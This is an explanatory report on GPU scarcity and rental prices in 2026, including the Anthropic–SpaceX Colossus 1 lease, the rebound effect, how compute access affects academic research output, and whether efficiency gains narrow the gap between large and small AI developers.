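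SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU had sold out by early 2026. Customers who already had GPUs kept them despite rising prices, since they might not be able to get them back.

The last option is to rent from another customer. By early December, brokers said AI start-ups were quietly offering surplus capacity for rent, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Resale can put idle GPUs to use if the original contract allows it and the new tenant can work with the hardware in its current location.

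Large buyers have an advantage in most of these arrangements. Suppose a start-up wants 1,000 GPUs for three years at $3 per GPU-hour. The contract is worth about $79 million, and if the seller asks for a quarter in advance, the start-up needs nearly $20 million before it has run anything. The seller may have borrowed to buy the chips and has to judge whether the start-up will still be paying in the third year, when newer chips may have made the agreed price look expensive.

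An established company is a safer tenant and can often borrow from its own suppliers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Sellers also prefer large tenants because they can lease 20,000 closely connected GPUs under one contract. Splitting the GPUs among twenty tenants would require twenty credit checks, and no tenant would pay extra for a network that joins all 20,000.

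According to SemiAnalysis, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), large laboratories and cloud companies could raise money more easily than others for most of 2026, and they signed five-year contracts for almost all new GPU capacity. Hardly anyone could rent GPUs on contracts shorter than three years.

Smaller customers also paid more when they did find GPUs. Until November, SpaceX charged about $15 to $15.50 an hour for each Blackwell GPU in a small cluster, while Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*, which also draws on SemiAnalysis' research. Small customers therefore paid about 25% to 55% more.

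Even large buyers of computing face some risk to their supply. Anthropic warns investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with it, could put their own computing needs first. It has begun arranging its own data centres with other partners, partly for this reason.

### How Colossus 1 changed hands

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its Grok models. This is the largest known transfer of compute between rivals. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the capacity as more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within a month.

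Anthropic badly needed the computing capacity it leased from SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company had been limiting how much developers could use its models. On the day the deal was announced, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for most paying users and stopped lowering them at busy times. It credited both the SpaceX agreement and its other recent deals, so the lease explains only part of the change.

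SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, had its own reasons to rent capacity to Anthropic. Constantin relays a Bloomberg report that the other two campuses were more than ten miles away and that the network at Colossus 1 was ageing. SpaceX was already training its next model at Colossus 2, where all the chips were of one generation. Its AI business had also made an operating loss of $2.47 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent was $3.75 billion a quarter.

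*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies described their GPU deal to regulators. By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs, including some at Colossus 2. At $1.25 billion a month, that is about $5.27 per GPU-hour, assuming 730 hours in a month. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, but not before January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

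The lease initially appears to be strong evidence that markets move compute to those who can use it best. SpaceX had a site that it struggled to use for training, and xAI's reported utilisation was very low. Anthropic had customers waiting, and much of its work is inference, which is less affected than training by a slow link to another campus.

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows only that compute moved to a company that valued it highly and could pay for it. Anthropic hasn't published its utilisation there, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the GPUs now do more useful work. A rich company with poor software could have made the same offer, but the minimum purchase was in effect an entire data centre, which ruled out small laboratories with better software.

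In June, SpaceX told regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". In November, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, the successor to the H100. SpaceX still expected to find tenants, but it began offering the H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the price of recent deals.

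Meanwhile, SpaceX had become short of compute. In early December, Musk publicly asked to rent GB300s, one of Nvidia's newer systems, to run Grok, so that SpaceX could use all the unleased capacity at Colossus 2 for training. He wanted only chips that were already running. A company can sensibly lease out one kind of GPU and rent another, since an old site may suit its tenant better than its owner. But SpaceX couldn't quickly take back what it had leased to Anthropic, even if its own need had become more urgent. Contracts can move compute between companies within a month and then commit it for much longer.

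### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes something cheaper, people usually use more of it. This extra use, called the rebound effect, offsets some or all of the saving. Economists call the extreme case, in which total use rises, the Jevons paradox.

Whether that happens depends on the demand elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose efficiency rises by a factor g, so that each GPU-hour produces g times as much output, and the price of output falls by the same factor. With a demand elasticity of ε, customers buy g^ε times as much output. Each unit needs only 1/g as many GPU-hours, so

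GPU-hours demanded = g^(ε − 1) times the original number.

If efficiency doubles and the price halves, an elasticity of 1.5 raises output by a factor of 2.83 and GPU-hours by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by only 41% and GPU-hours fall by 29%. With an elasticity of 1, GPU-hours don't change.

This assumes that providers pass on the whole saving. If the cost halves but the provider cuts its price by only a fifth, customers with an elasticity of 1.5 buy about 1.4 times as much, and the GPU-hours needed fall by 30%. The assumption matters because Zhu's list prices for models already on sale hardly fell.

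The calculation also assumes that anyone who wants another GPU can get one. If the number of GPUs is fixed, stronger demand raises their rent instead. Doubling efficiency then doubles total output, and the price of that output has to fall until customers will buy it all. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price falls by 37%, so a GPU-hour that produces twice as much earns 26% more. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 75%, and a GPU-hour earns half as much as before.

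| Demand elasticity | GPU-hours demanded, if supply can grow | Earnings per GPU-hour, if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% lower | 50% lower |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 41% higher | 26% higher |

GPUs can therefore stay scarce, and even become more expensive, while everyone uses them more efficiently. If the elasticity of demand is above 1, a small company that can't afford GPUs today may be even less able to afford them after an efficiency gain, though it can buy finished output from someone else for less.

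### Why efficiency may raise spending on compute

Epoch AI argued that more efficient AI would probably raise spending on compute, both in total and as a share of the economy. Many commentators had predicted after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model that more efficient AI would need fewer GPUs.

The argument relies on two effects. In the performance effect, each developer gets a better model for the same spending, which makes large training runs more attractive. In what Epoch AI calls the substitution effect, cheaper, better AI can replace other things companies pay for, especially human labour. If AI replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), companies shift spending towards it as it gets cheaper.

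The main evidence is that efficiency and spending have already risen together. The compute needed to pre-train a model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, while spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold. Greater efficiency therefore doesn't always reduce spending. This doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because AI models also gained many new abilities during that time, and investors became much more willing to pay for them.

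Epoch AI avoids relying on the Jevons paradox. Most studies of modern energy markets find a rebound too weak to raise total energy use, and drivers of more efficient cars mostly spend less on fuel. Computers are a mixed precedent, since American spending on them grew to about 1% of the economy by 2000 and then shrank as a share, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, much as a person who already has a phone gains little from a second.

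The prediction therefore depends on AI continuing to open up new uses. If developers only make today's chatbots cheaper, demand will eventually level off and efficiency will reduce the need for GPUs. If AI can take over a large part of human work, demand has far more room to grow. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and spending on computing hardware about 0.6%, so hardware spending could rise a hundredfold before it matched current wages.

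### GPU rents in 2026

Rental prices give some idea of how scarce GPUs were during the year. However, the price a provider advertises may differ from what customers paid, and prices for long contracts and hourly rentals can move in different directions.

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' index. Industry sources in China described a smaller rise of 20–30%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*.

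Short-term prices for newer chips rose faster. The price to rent a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to an index from Ornn, a GPU trading platform. Tunguz, a venture investor, noticed that jumps in the price tended to coincide with the release of major models. A better model could plausibly attract a rush of users, but new models appear so often that the timing is weak evidence that releases caused the jumps.

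By 16 October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in a month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares this with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised on-demand prices. The two samples cover different providers and rentals, so the 22% gap doesn't mean that customers negotiated a discount. Calculating a trend from a September transaction price and an October advertised price would greatly overstate the rise.

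H100 rents rose by nearly 60% over the year to late November, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). This is unusual for a chip released in 2022, since computer hardware normally loses value as it ages.

Prices for newer chips had begun to fall by then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus that tested the belief in endless demand for Nvidia's chips. How far prices fell depends heavily on what one measures.

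| Price | Kind | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and GB300 | Rental contracts | 10% lower in November | 凤凰网 |
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips | Multi-year contracts | 30–40% lower within weeks | 凤凰网 |
| B300 | Transactions, Ornn index | 24% lower since mid-October | Parekh |
| B200 | Hourly rentals, Ornn index | 8.8% lower from 8 to 24 November | 凤凰网 |
| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters | Asking price | 20–35% lower | 钛媒体 |

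The 30–40% fall in Nvidia chip rental prices comes from The Information, as relayed in 凤凰网's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), and applies only to some chips. The same article quotes Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, who had just been offered three- to five-year contracts at 20% below October's average. Prices did fall, but the 30–40% figure exaggerates how far the whole market moved.

SemiAnalysis attributes the drop more to new supply than to weaker demand. Nvidia and several partners were preparing over 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts. New American export rules also stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asia (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). That freed about 300 megawatts for new tenants, roughly the capacity of Colossus 1.

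The Information also cites higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres. Higher borrowing costs could lower rents, because customers can commit to less. Construction delays explain the unsold servers better than they explain the falling rents. A company with nowhere to install new chips buys fewer of them, but it should be willing to pay more for chips that are already running.

### Rebound or short supply

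For much of 2026, GPU rents rose while AI output became cheaper, as one would expect from a strong rebound effect. Parekh notes that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and their November peak, while Anthropic's prices per token fell 49%. But several other things changed at the same time, including the models.

To estimate how much the rebound could explain, suppose in the fixed-supply calculation that efficiency rose 3.2-fold over a year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues found for everything except hardware and margins, and that the stock of compute tripled, as it did in 2025. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the efficiency gain would raise earnings per GPU-hour by 47%, but the extra chips would more than cancel this, leaving earnings 29% lower than at the start of the year. For efficiency alone to produce the 60% rise in H100 rents despite the extra chips, the elasticity would have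 to be about 3.3.

Nobody has measured the elasticity, so a value that high is possible. More plausibly, demand also grew for other reasons, mainly because models could do new kinds of work. The effects of lower costs and new capabilities are hard to separate in practice, because an AI agent that finishes a task it used to fail has become more capable and has also cut the cost of a finished task.

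Without supply limits, high rents would attract enough new chips to bring rents back down. Memory is one such limit. SemiAnalysis reported that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, which makes new GPUs more expensive and supports the rents of old ones. According to *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia indicated in August that the industry's production could fall about $100 billion short of customers' needs in 2027. Nvidia benefits when customers fear a shortage and order early, so its forecast warrants some caution.

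Even finished chips need electricity, cooling, land and building permits. Air Street Press argues that these, along with debt, have become the tighter constraint.

The November fall is further evidence that supply and finance drive short-term changes in rent. New capacity was on its way, export rules had left owners of other capacity looking for renters, and credit had tightened, but GPUs had not suddenly become less efficient. Over several years, efficiency probably has a larger influence, because it affects how many uses of AI are worth paying for.

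The shortage eased first for small customers. SpaceX's new price for small clusters was about what its largest customers already paid, and buyers could again negotiate for as many as 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027. But according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk said that only clusters of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper and that tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive. He sells both, so he has an interest in reporting strong demand. If he is right, the GPUs that a small company needs to run a model became easier to rent at the end of 2026, but the large clusters needed for frontier training did not become easier to rent.

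## Whether access to GPUs changes what universities and smaller groups achieve

Most university researchers share their institution's machines with colleagues instead of renting GPUs, so they are not looking to rent large GPU clusters.

A research group can be short of compute even when it has GPUs. It may never get enough of them at once for the experiment it wants to run, or it may lack people who can make them work together. A group with four GPUs has 1,460 GPU-days a year, more than the 192 GPU-days originally used to train Pythia-1B, a small open language model. But that training ran on 64 GPUs for three days. On four GPUs it would take 48 days, and a group that has to give the GPUs back after a week would have to rejoin the queue repeatedly to finish.

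### What academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about how many GPUs they could use for a single experiment, and for how long. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. 41% said their cluster did not support jobs on more than one node. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

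About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, partly because of its price. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

The survey was small and spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack in April 2024, so people frustrated with their GPUs may have been more likely to answer. Access to GPUs also varied widely, from a professor at an American liberal arts college with four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer to Swiss universities that were about to share 10,000 H100s. American universities were buying far fewer. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced one of 350,000.

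Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academics would need to train well-known models. Even with the best software settings they could find, training time depended heavily on the type of GPU.

| Hardware | Days to train Pythia-1B | Days to train Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Four RTX 3090s (gaming GPUs) | 77 | 1,769 |
| Four A6000s (workstation GPUs) | 40 | 819 |
| Four A100s | 18 | 170 |
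| Four H100s | 8 | 69 |

Software settings also mattered. Four A100s would take 41 days to train Pythia-1B with ordinary settings, and finding the best settings helped as much as more than doubling the number of GPUs. The gains came from compiling the model, using ready-made fused kernels and trying up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods. Nine of the 20 model and hardware pairings compared would not run with ordinary settings, but all of them ran with the best ones.

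These times are extrapolated from a few training steps on random data, so they leave out crashes and slow storage. They still show that a group without a good engineer can have much less usable compute than a group with one, even if their machines are identical. Most respondents could not train the larger model either way, because few academics can get four A100s for 170 days.

### The case that unequal compute shapes research

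Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed called the gap between well-equipped researchers and others the "compute divide". According to Axios' *Inequality grows in AI research* (2020), they studied more than 170,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Large technology companies and elite universities increasingly dominated the most important conferences as AI research came to need more compute.

Ahmed and Wahed also estimated how publishing would have developed without the sudden rise of deep learning after 2012. Comparing that estimate with what happened can show that deep learning changed who publishes. It is weaker evidence that compute caused the change, because deep learning also made large datasets and specialist staff more valuable, and companies and elite universities had more of those too.

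In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) identified which of 650 notable models used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one on their own.

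They found a similar pattern in about 1.2 million publications on 25 machine learning topics. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related terms in a topic's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, the fall was 2.43%.

The academic share of papers on a topic can fall even if no academics leave it. If academics publish 900 papers a year and companies publish 100, the academic share is 90%. If companies then publish 400 and academics still publish 900, the share falls to 69%. Companies may also favour compute-intensive topics because those topics are easier to turn into products.

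Some academics probably changed what they worked on. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Google had trained and released BERT, so researchers could study a large language model without paying to train one.

Money is only one suggested obstacle to large training runs at universities. Running a large cluster requires staff who can split a model across machines and deal with hardware failures, but PhD students often work alone or in small teams. A university that received 1,000 GPUs might therefore have trouble using them for a single large run.

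### What researchers say limits them

Compute is less prominent when researchers themselves explain what holds them back. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in the United States for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They received 533 replies, 410 of them complete. About two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

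When asked about the project that had contributed most to their field, about 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

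In the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because of compute, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Academics and company researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, although companies' GPUs may have done more computation per hour. Heavy users of compute, especially those in universities, worried most about future access.

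Most replies came in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, so the survey predates the boom in language-model research. It also left out researchers outside the United States and most students who had not yet published at a leading venue, because the contact list covered only published authors and people in AI jobs. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the list replied. Researchers may also prefer to credit a successful project to skill rather than computing power.

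One respondent described another limitation of the answers: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Someone who has learned to avoid ideas that need many GPUs may seldom reject a project for lack of them, even though having more would change their research.

The survey is good evidence that much AI research in 2022 didn't need large amounts of compute. It doesn't contradict Besiroglu and colleagues, because their strongest evidence is about the largest models, and few respondents were trying to build those.

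### What publication records show

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected 5,889 papers on foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks. The papers appeared at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and the median paper used four GPUs. Institutions with more total processing speed tended to produce more-cited papers, but the number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations.

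Hao and colleagues also report that greater GPU access was associated with higher acceptance rates at the eight conferences. Their evidence is weak, because only one of the eight, ICLR, publishes the papers it rejects. ICLR's rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than its accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

Only about 16.5% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, and those numbers were often too low. Hao and colleagues could compare the paper with the author's own account in 140 cases. About 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, perhaps because papers tend to leave out experiments that didn't work, and 15% had used fewer.

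In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language research between 2020 and 2025. For 5,360 of these papers, they could measure GPU capability, which they defined as the number of GPUs in the paper's largest setup multiplied by their peak speed.

In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capability had 84% to 90% of the total capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. GPUs were therefore spread much less evenly than citations, but that could be true even if every researcher benefited from having more GPUs. Citations would be proportional to hardware only if a paper that used 100 times as much hardware as another also got 100 times as many citations, which hardly anyone expects.

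The regression is more informative. Among 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in citation percentile (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding GPU capability to the model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citation rank. When citations were ranked another way, the estimate fell to 1.3 points and was not statistically significant.

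Neither study shows what would happen if a group received more GPUs. Well-equipped laboratories tend to have well-known researchers, whose papers would attract citations anyway, so the correlation may overstate the benefit. When Chen and colleagues accounted for the authors' and institutions' earlier records, the effect shrank from 3.1 points to 2.7 in the papers with enough data. Peak speed is also a crude measure of compute, since it doesn't include how long anyone used the GPUs. Random errors in such a measure usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

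Looking only at published papers could completely hide the benefit of having more GPUs. Suppose two equally good groups each have ten ideas, four of which need 64 GPUs. The group with 64 GPUs publishes ten papers, and the group with four GPUs publishes six. If all 16 papers attract the same number of citations, comparing citations per paper would show no effect of compute, even though the first group published two thirds more papers, because the four papers the second group couldn't produce don't appear in publication records.

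### When a formula decides who gets compute

XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded until 2022, came close to the kind of randomised trial suggested earlier for AI laboratories.

Researchers applied each quarter with a detailed plan and the results of test runs. A committee of about 60 scientists recommended how much compute each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Staff then moved awards from overbooked machines to similar machines with room. If demand still exceeded supply, a formula reduced the awards. It cut large awards more than small ones and favoured projects with NSF funding, but did not account for how promising a project was.

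Two similar projects could therefore receive different amounts of compute because one applied when the machines were busier. Suppose the committee recommended a million units for each, but one received 90% of that and the other 70%. Across many such pairs, an average difference in later output would be due to the compute.

Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, used this process to study 711 grants from 2015 to 2022. They compared the number of papers from each grant with the share of its recommended compute that it received:

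ln(papers) = 0.902 × share received + other factors.

The other factors are the amount of compute recommended, the share of NSF funding, the field and the starting year. A grant that received ten percentage points more of its recommended compute produced about 9% more papers (a factor of e^0.0902). The standard error implies a 95% range of about 4% to 15%.

Boudou and McKeon report a 15% increase, which is too high for this coefficient. They appear to have calculated that going from no compute to the full amount gives a 146% increase, then divided that by ten. This overstates the effect of a small change because percentage increases compound. A second version of their analysis uses the amount of compute instead of the share, and implies that 10% more compute led to about 6% more papers.

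The second estimate is an elasticity of 0.61, close to the 0.6 weight on compute in the earlier CES examples. The match may be a coincidence, since the 95% range runs from about 0.25 to 0.97 and the number of papers is a rough measure of research.

Extra compute also affected what researchers studied. Researchers who received ten percentage points more of the recommended amount wrote papers using concepts that were about 7% less common in other researchers' work, and each paper covered about 4% more concepts. Average citations per paper did not change significantly. Findings about the most unusual or least-cited paper from each grant are harder to interpret, because a grant that produces more papers is likely to have more extreme ones by chance.

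The share a project received was unrelated to the lead researcher's seniority, type of university or earlier publications, so the formula doesn't seem to have favoured stronger researchers by accident.

The estimate could still be too high as a measure of total output. Boudou and McKeon counted papers that credited XSEDE or that researchers had reported to it. A researcher whose award fell short might have finished the work on another machine and published it without mentioning XSEDE. Interviews suggest this was difficult, since users described university clusters as too small for their projects.

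Materials research, the most common field in the sample, is also very different from AI research. Two GPU systems supplied less than 6% of the compute on the ten most-used machines, and the rest came mainly from CPU systems. Every project in the sample received some compute, and nine in ten got at least 59% of what the committee recommended. The study is the best evidence that compute limits what academics produce, but it can't show what an AI group would do if it went from four GPUs to 400.

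### When universities got their first computers

A larger change came in the 1950s and 1960s, when American universities acquired their first digital computers. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) traced about 2,200 installations at 184 universities. Similar universities often got the same machine years apart. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago received one as a gift in 1958.

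A university that buys a computer may be expanding in other ways too, so comparing whole universities could mislead. Aldighieri and Malpassi also compared subjects within each university. Subjects that had relied heavily on calculation by hand or with mechanical devices in the early 1940s stood to gain most. If these subjects pulled ahead of others only after the computer arrived, and later at universities that got one later, the computer is a likely cause.

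Ten years after installation, output in the calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences had grown by about 15% relative to other areas, and their papers received about 22% more citations each. In the social sciences the gains were 10% and 32%. The growth came partly from problems that scientists had long understood but could not do the calculations for. For example, Lewis Fry Richardson described the numerical method for weather forecasting in 1922, but researchers first made it work on a computer around 1950.

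Computers therefore helped most where a lack of computing power had been holding research back. This fits the Georgetown survey, in which heavy users of compute were the most worried about getting enough. The pattern also suggests that giving every AI researcher the same number of GPUs would help some a great deal and others hardly at all. But a first computer made new kinds of work possible, so these percentages are a poor guide to the value of a fifth GPU to a group that already has four.

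### Public computing schemes

In the United States, the main public scheme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. CSET estimated that its capacity at launch was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Much of that was Summit, an older supercomputer with about 27,500 GPUs. CSET also notes that NAIRR projects could use Summit for only a limited part of its running time, and that its operators planned to close it in October 2024.

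In its first two and a half years, the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. If they had all shared 5,000 H100s equally at once, each would have had five or six, only slightly more than the typical academic in the 2024 survey could already use. In practice, they used the machines at different times and for different amounts of work, so some had far more.

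Public computing capacity can also go mainly to institutions that already do well. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. These universities have more people who need a supercomputer, so this doesn't prove that the schemes favoured them. CSET nevertheless warns that providing large-scale compute could increase existing inequalities, because the researchers most eager to apply may be those who already use the most.

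The NSF is now making the pilot permanent. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Hoke (2026) reports in *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* that a second award, for a data platform, brings the NSF's investment at the University of California San Diego to nearly $60 million.

In August, NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, that would rent about 4,200 H100s for a year if none of it went to staff or data. At the June rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX the same amount in less than three days.

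Other governments widen access to compute in different ways. Britain set up its own AI Research Resource, the European Union's AI factories give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers, and India subsidises GPU rental. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that the compute divide may be narrower in China, where government-backed laboratories help train large models.

Counts of GPUs and users are a poor way to compare these schemes because they don't show whether access made new work possible. A scheme could fill every GPU with work that its users would otherwise have done elsewhere, or leave many idle while enabling a few projects that nobody could have run before. XSEDE's records offer a cheap way to measure this difference. Any scheme with more demand than capacity could record what its reviewers recommend and what each project receives, cut allocations by a fixed formula,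 and track the results.

Schemes also have to decide what to provide besides chips. Gelles and colleagues asked which kinds of government support would be useful, allowing more than one answer. Grants received 325 votes, compute 268, data 238 and technical staff 148. Grants may have led because they can pay for any of the others. The lower figure for technical staff is a little surprising given how much Khandelwal and colleagues gained from better settings, but researchers may not know how much speed they are losing.

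### Better scheduling or more chips

Better scheduling can let researchers run experiments that need many GPUs at once, without adding any GPUs to the total. If 16 groups with four GPUs each pooled them, each group could use all 64 for about 23 days a year. Each would have the same number of GPU-days as before, enough for seven training runs like the original Pythia-1B run.

Pooling requires similar GPUs, a fast network between them and someone to run the scheduler. Many universities in the 2024 survey could not run jobs across nodes. Groups also give up the convenience of a machine that is always available, which matters for the short tests that take up much of a student's day.

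A scheduler can also favour short waits over keeping machines fully used. In 2012, 99% of jobs on XSEDE's systems used fewer than 2,000 processor cores and 30% used only one, according to HPCwire's *XSEDE Panel Highlights Diversity of NSF Computing Resources* (2015). The San Diego Supercomputer Center therefore built its Comet system for small and medium jobs. The center awarded less computing time than Comet could provide so that people could start sooner, and it aimed to serve 10,000 users.

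XSEDE's experience also gives a rough idea of how much of a compute shortage efficiency gains could cover. In Boudou and McKeon's sample, the average project received 35.7 million units of compute, while reviewers thought it needed 41.7 million. The same machines would have covered that shortfall if they had done 17% more useful work, for example because users ran faster programs. Researchers had asked for 61.5 million units on average, which would have required 72% more useful work.

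XSEDE already moved awards between similar machines before cutting them, which helped, but demand still exceeded supply for most of the period. It took several new systems, opened in 2021, to nearly close the gap between recommended and awarded compute.

For an academic group that wants to train a billion-parameter model, better software and a shared cluster could plausibly help as much as doubling its GPUs, but they can't make frontier training feasible. A run on 60,000 H100s for 120 days, as in the earlier example for GPT-4.5, takes 7.2 million GPU-days. The same run would take more than 300 years on 64 H100s and almost four years on 5,000.

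## Whether efficiency gains narrow or widen the capability gap

Training a model as capable as GPT-4.5 won't always take 7.2 million GPU-days, because chips and algorithms keep improving. But the same improvements let the companies with the most GPUs train even more capable models. Whether smaller developers catch up depends on who benefits from each gain and on how one measures the capability gap.

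### One efficiency gain, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the problem with a short formula. A developer spends an amount i on training. Hardware turns that money into compute, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the compute into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Higher utilisation acts like a better chip, because each dollar buys more useful operations.

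Any efficiency gain has two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect, which comes from Epoch AI's argument about spending, is that the same money buys higher performance. If a dollar buys three times as much as it did last year, last year's model costs a third as much, and last year's budget buys a model that would have cost three times that budget a year ago.

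Suppose a large developer spends $100 million on each training run and a small one spends $1 million. Suppose also that efficiency triples every year and that a new capability would cost $300 million at today's efficiency.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Today's cost of what $1 million buys | Today's cost of what $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 million | $1 million | $100 million |
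| 1 | $100 million | $3 million | $300 million |
| 3 | $11 million | $27 million | $2.7 billion |
| 5 | $1.2 million | $243 million | $24 billion |
| 6 | $0.4 million | $729 million | $73 billion |

The large developer reaches the capability after one year and the small one after a little more than five. By then almost any company can afford it, but the large developer's models still use 100 times as much compute as the small one's.

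The small developer's delay is

lag = ln(ratio of budgets) / ln(yearly efficiency gain),

or 4.2 years here. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the lag would be two years, although the ratio of budgets would be the same. If the large developer also tripled its spending every year, the lag would grow by a year each year.

A one-off rise in MFU from 40% to 50% matters much less. If both developers achieve it, both reach the capability about 2.4 months sooner and the lag between them doesn't change. If only the large developer achieves it, the lag grows by 2.4 months.

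The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has an upper limit. Software for recognising handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company with 100 times the compute gains almost nothing on that task.

### Gaps in time, score and advantage

The capability gap can be measured in time, as how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, or in score, as the difference between them today. The two measures can change differently. Epoch AI once put the best open-weight models three months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed ones on its capability index. It later found a four-month lag for early 2026, which corresponds to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

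Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If it doubled every 2.2 months, the same lag would mean closed models could handle tasks four times as long.

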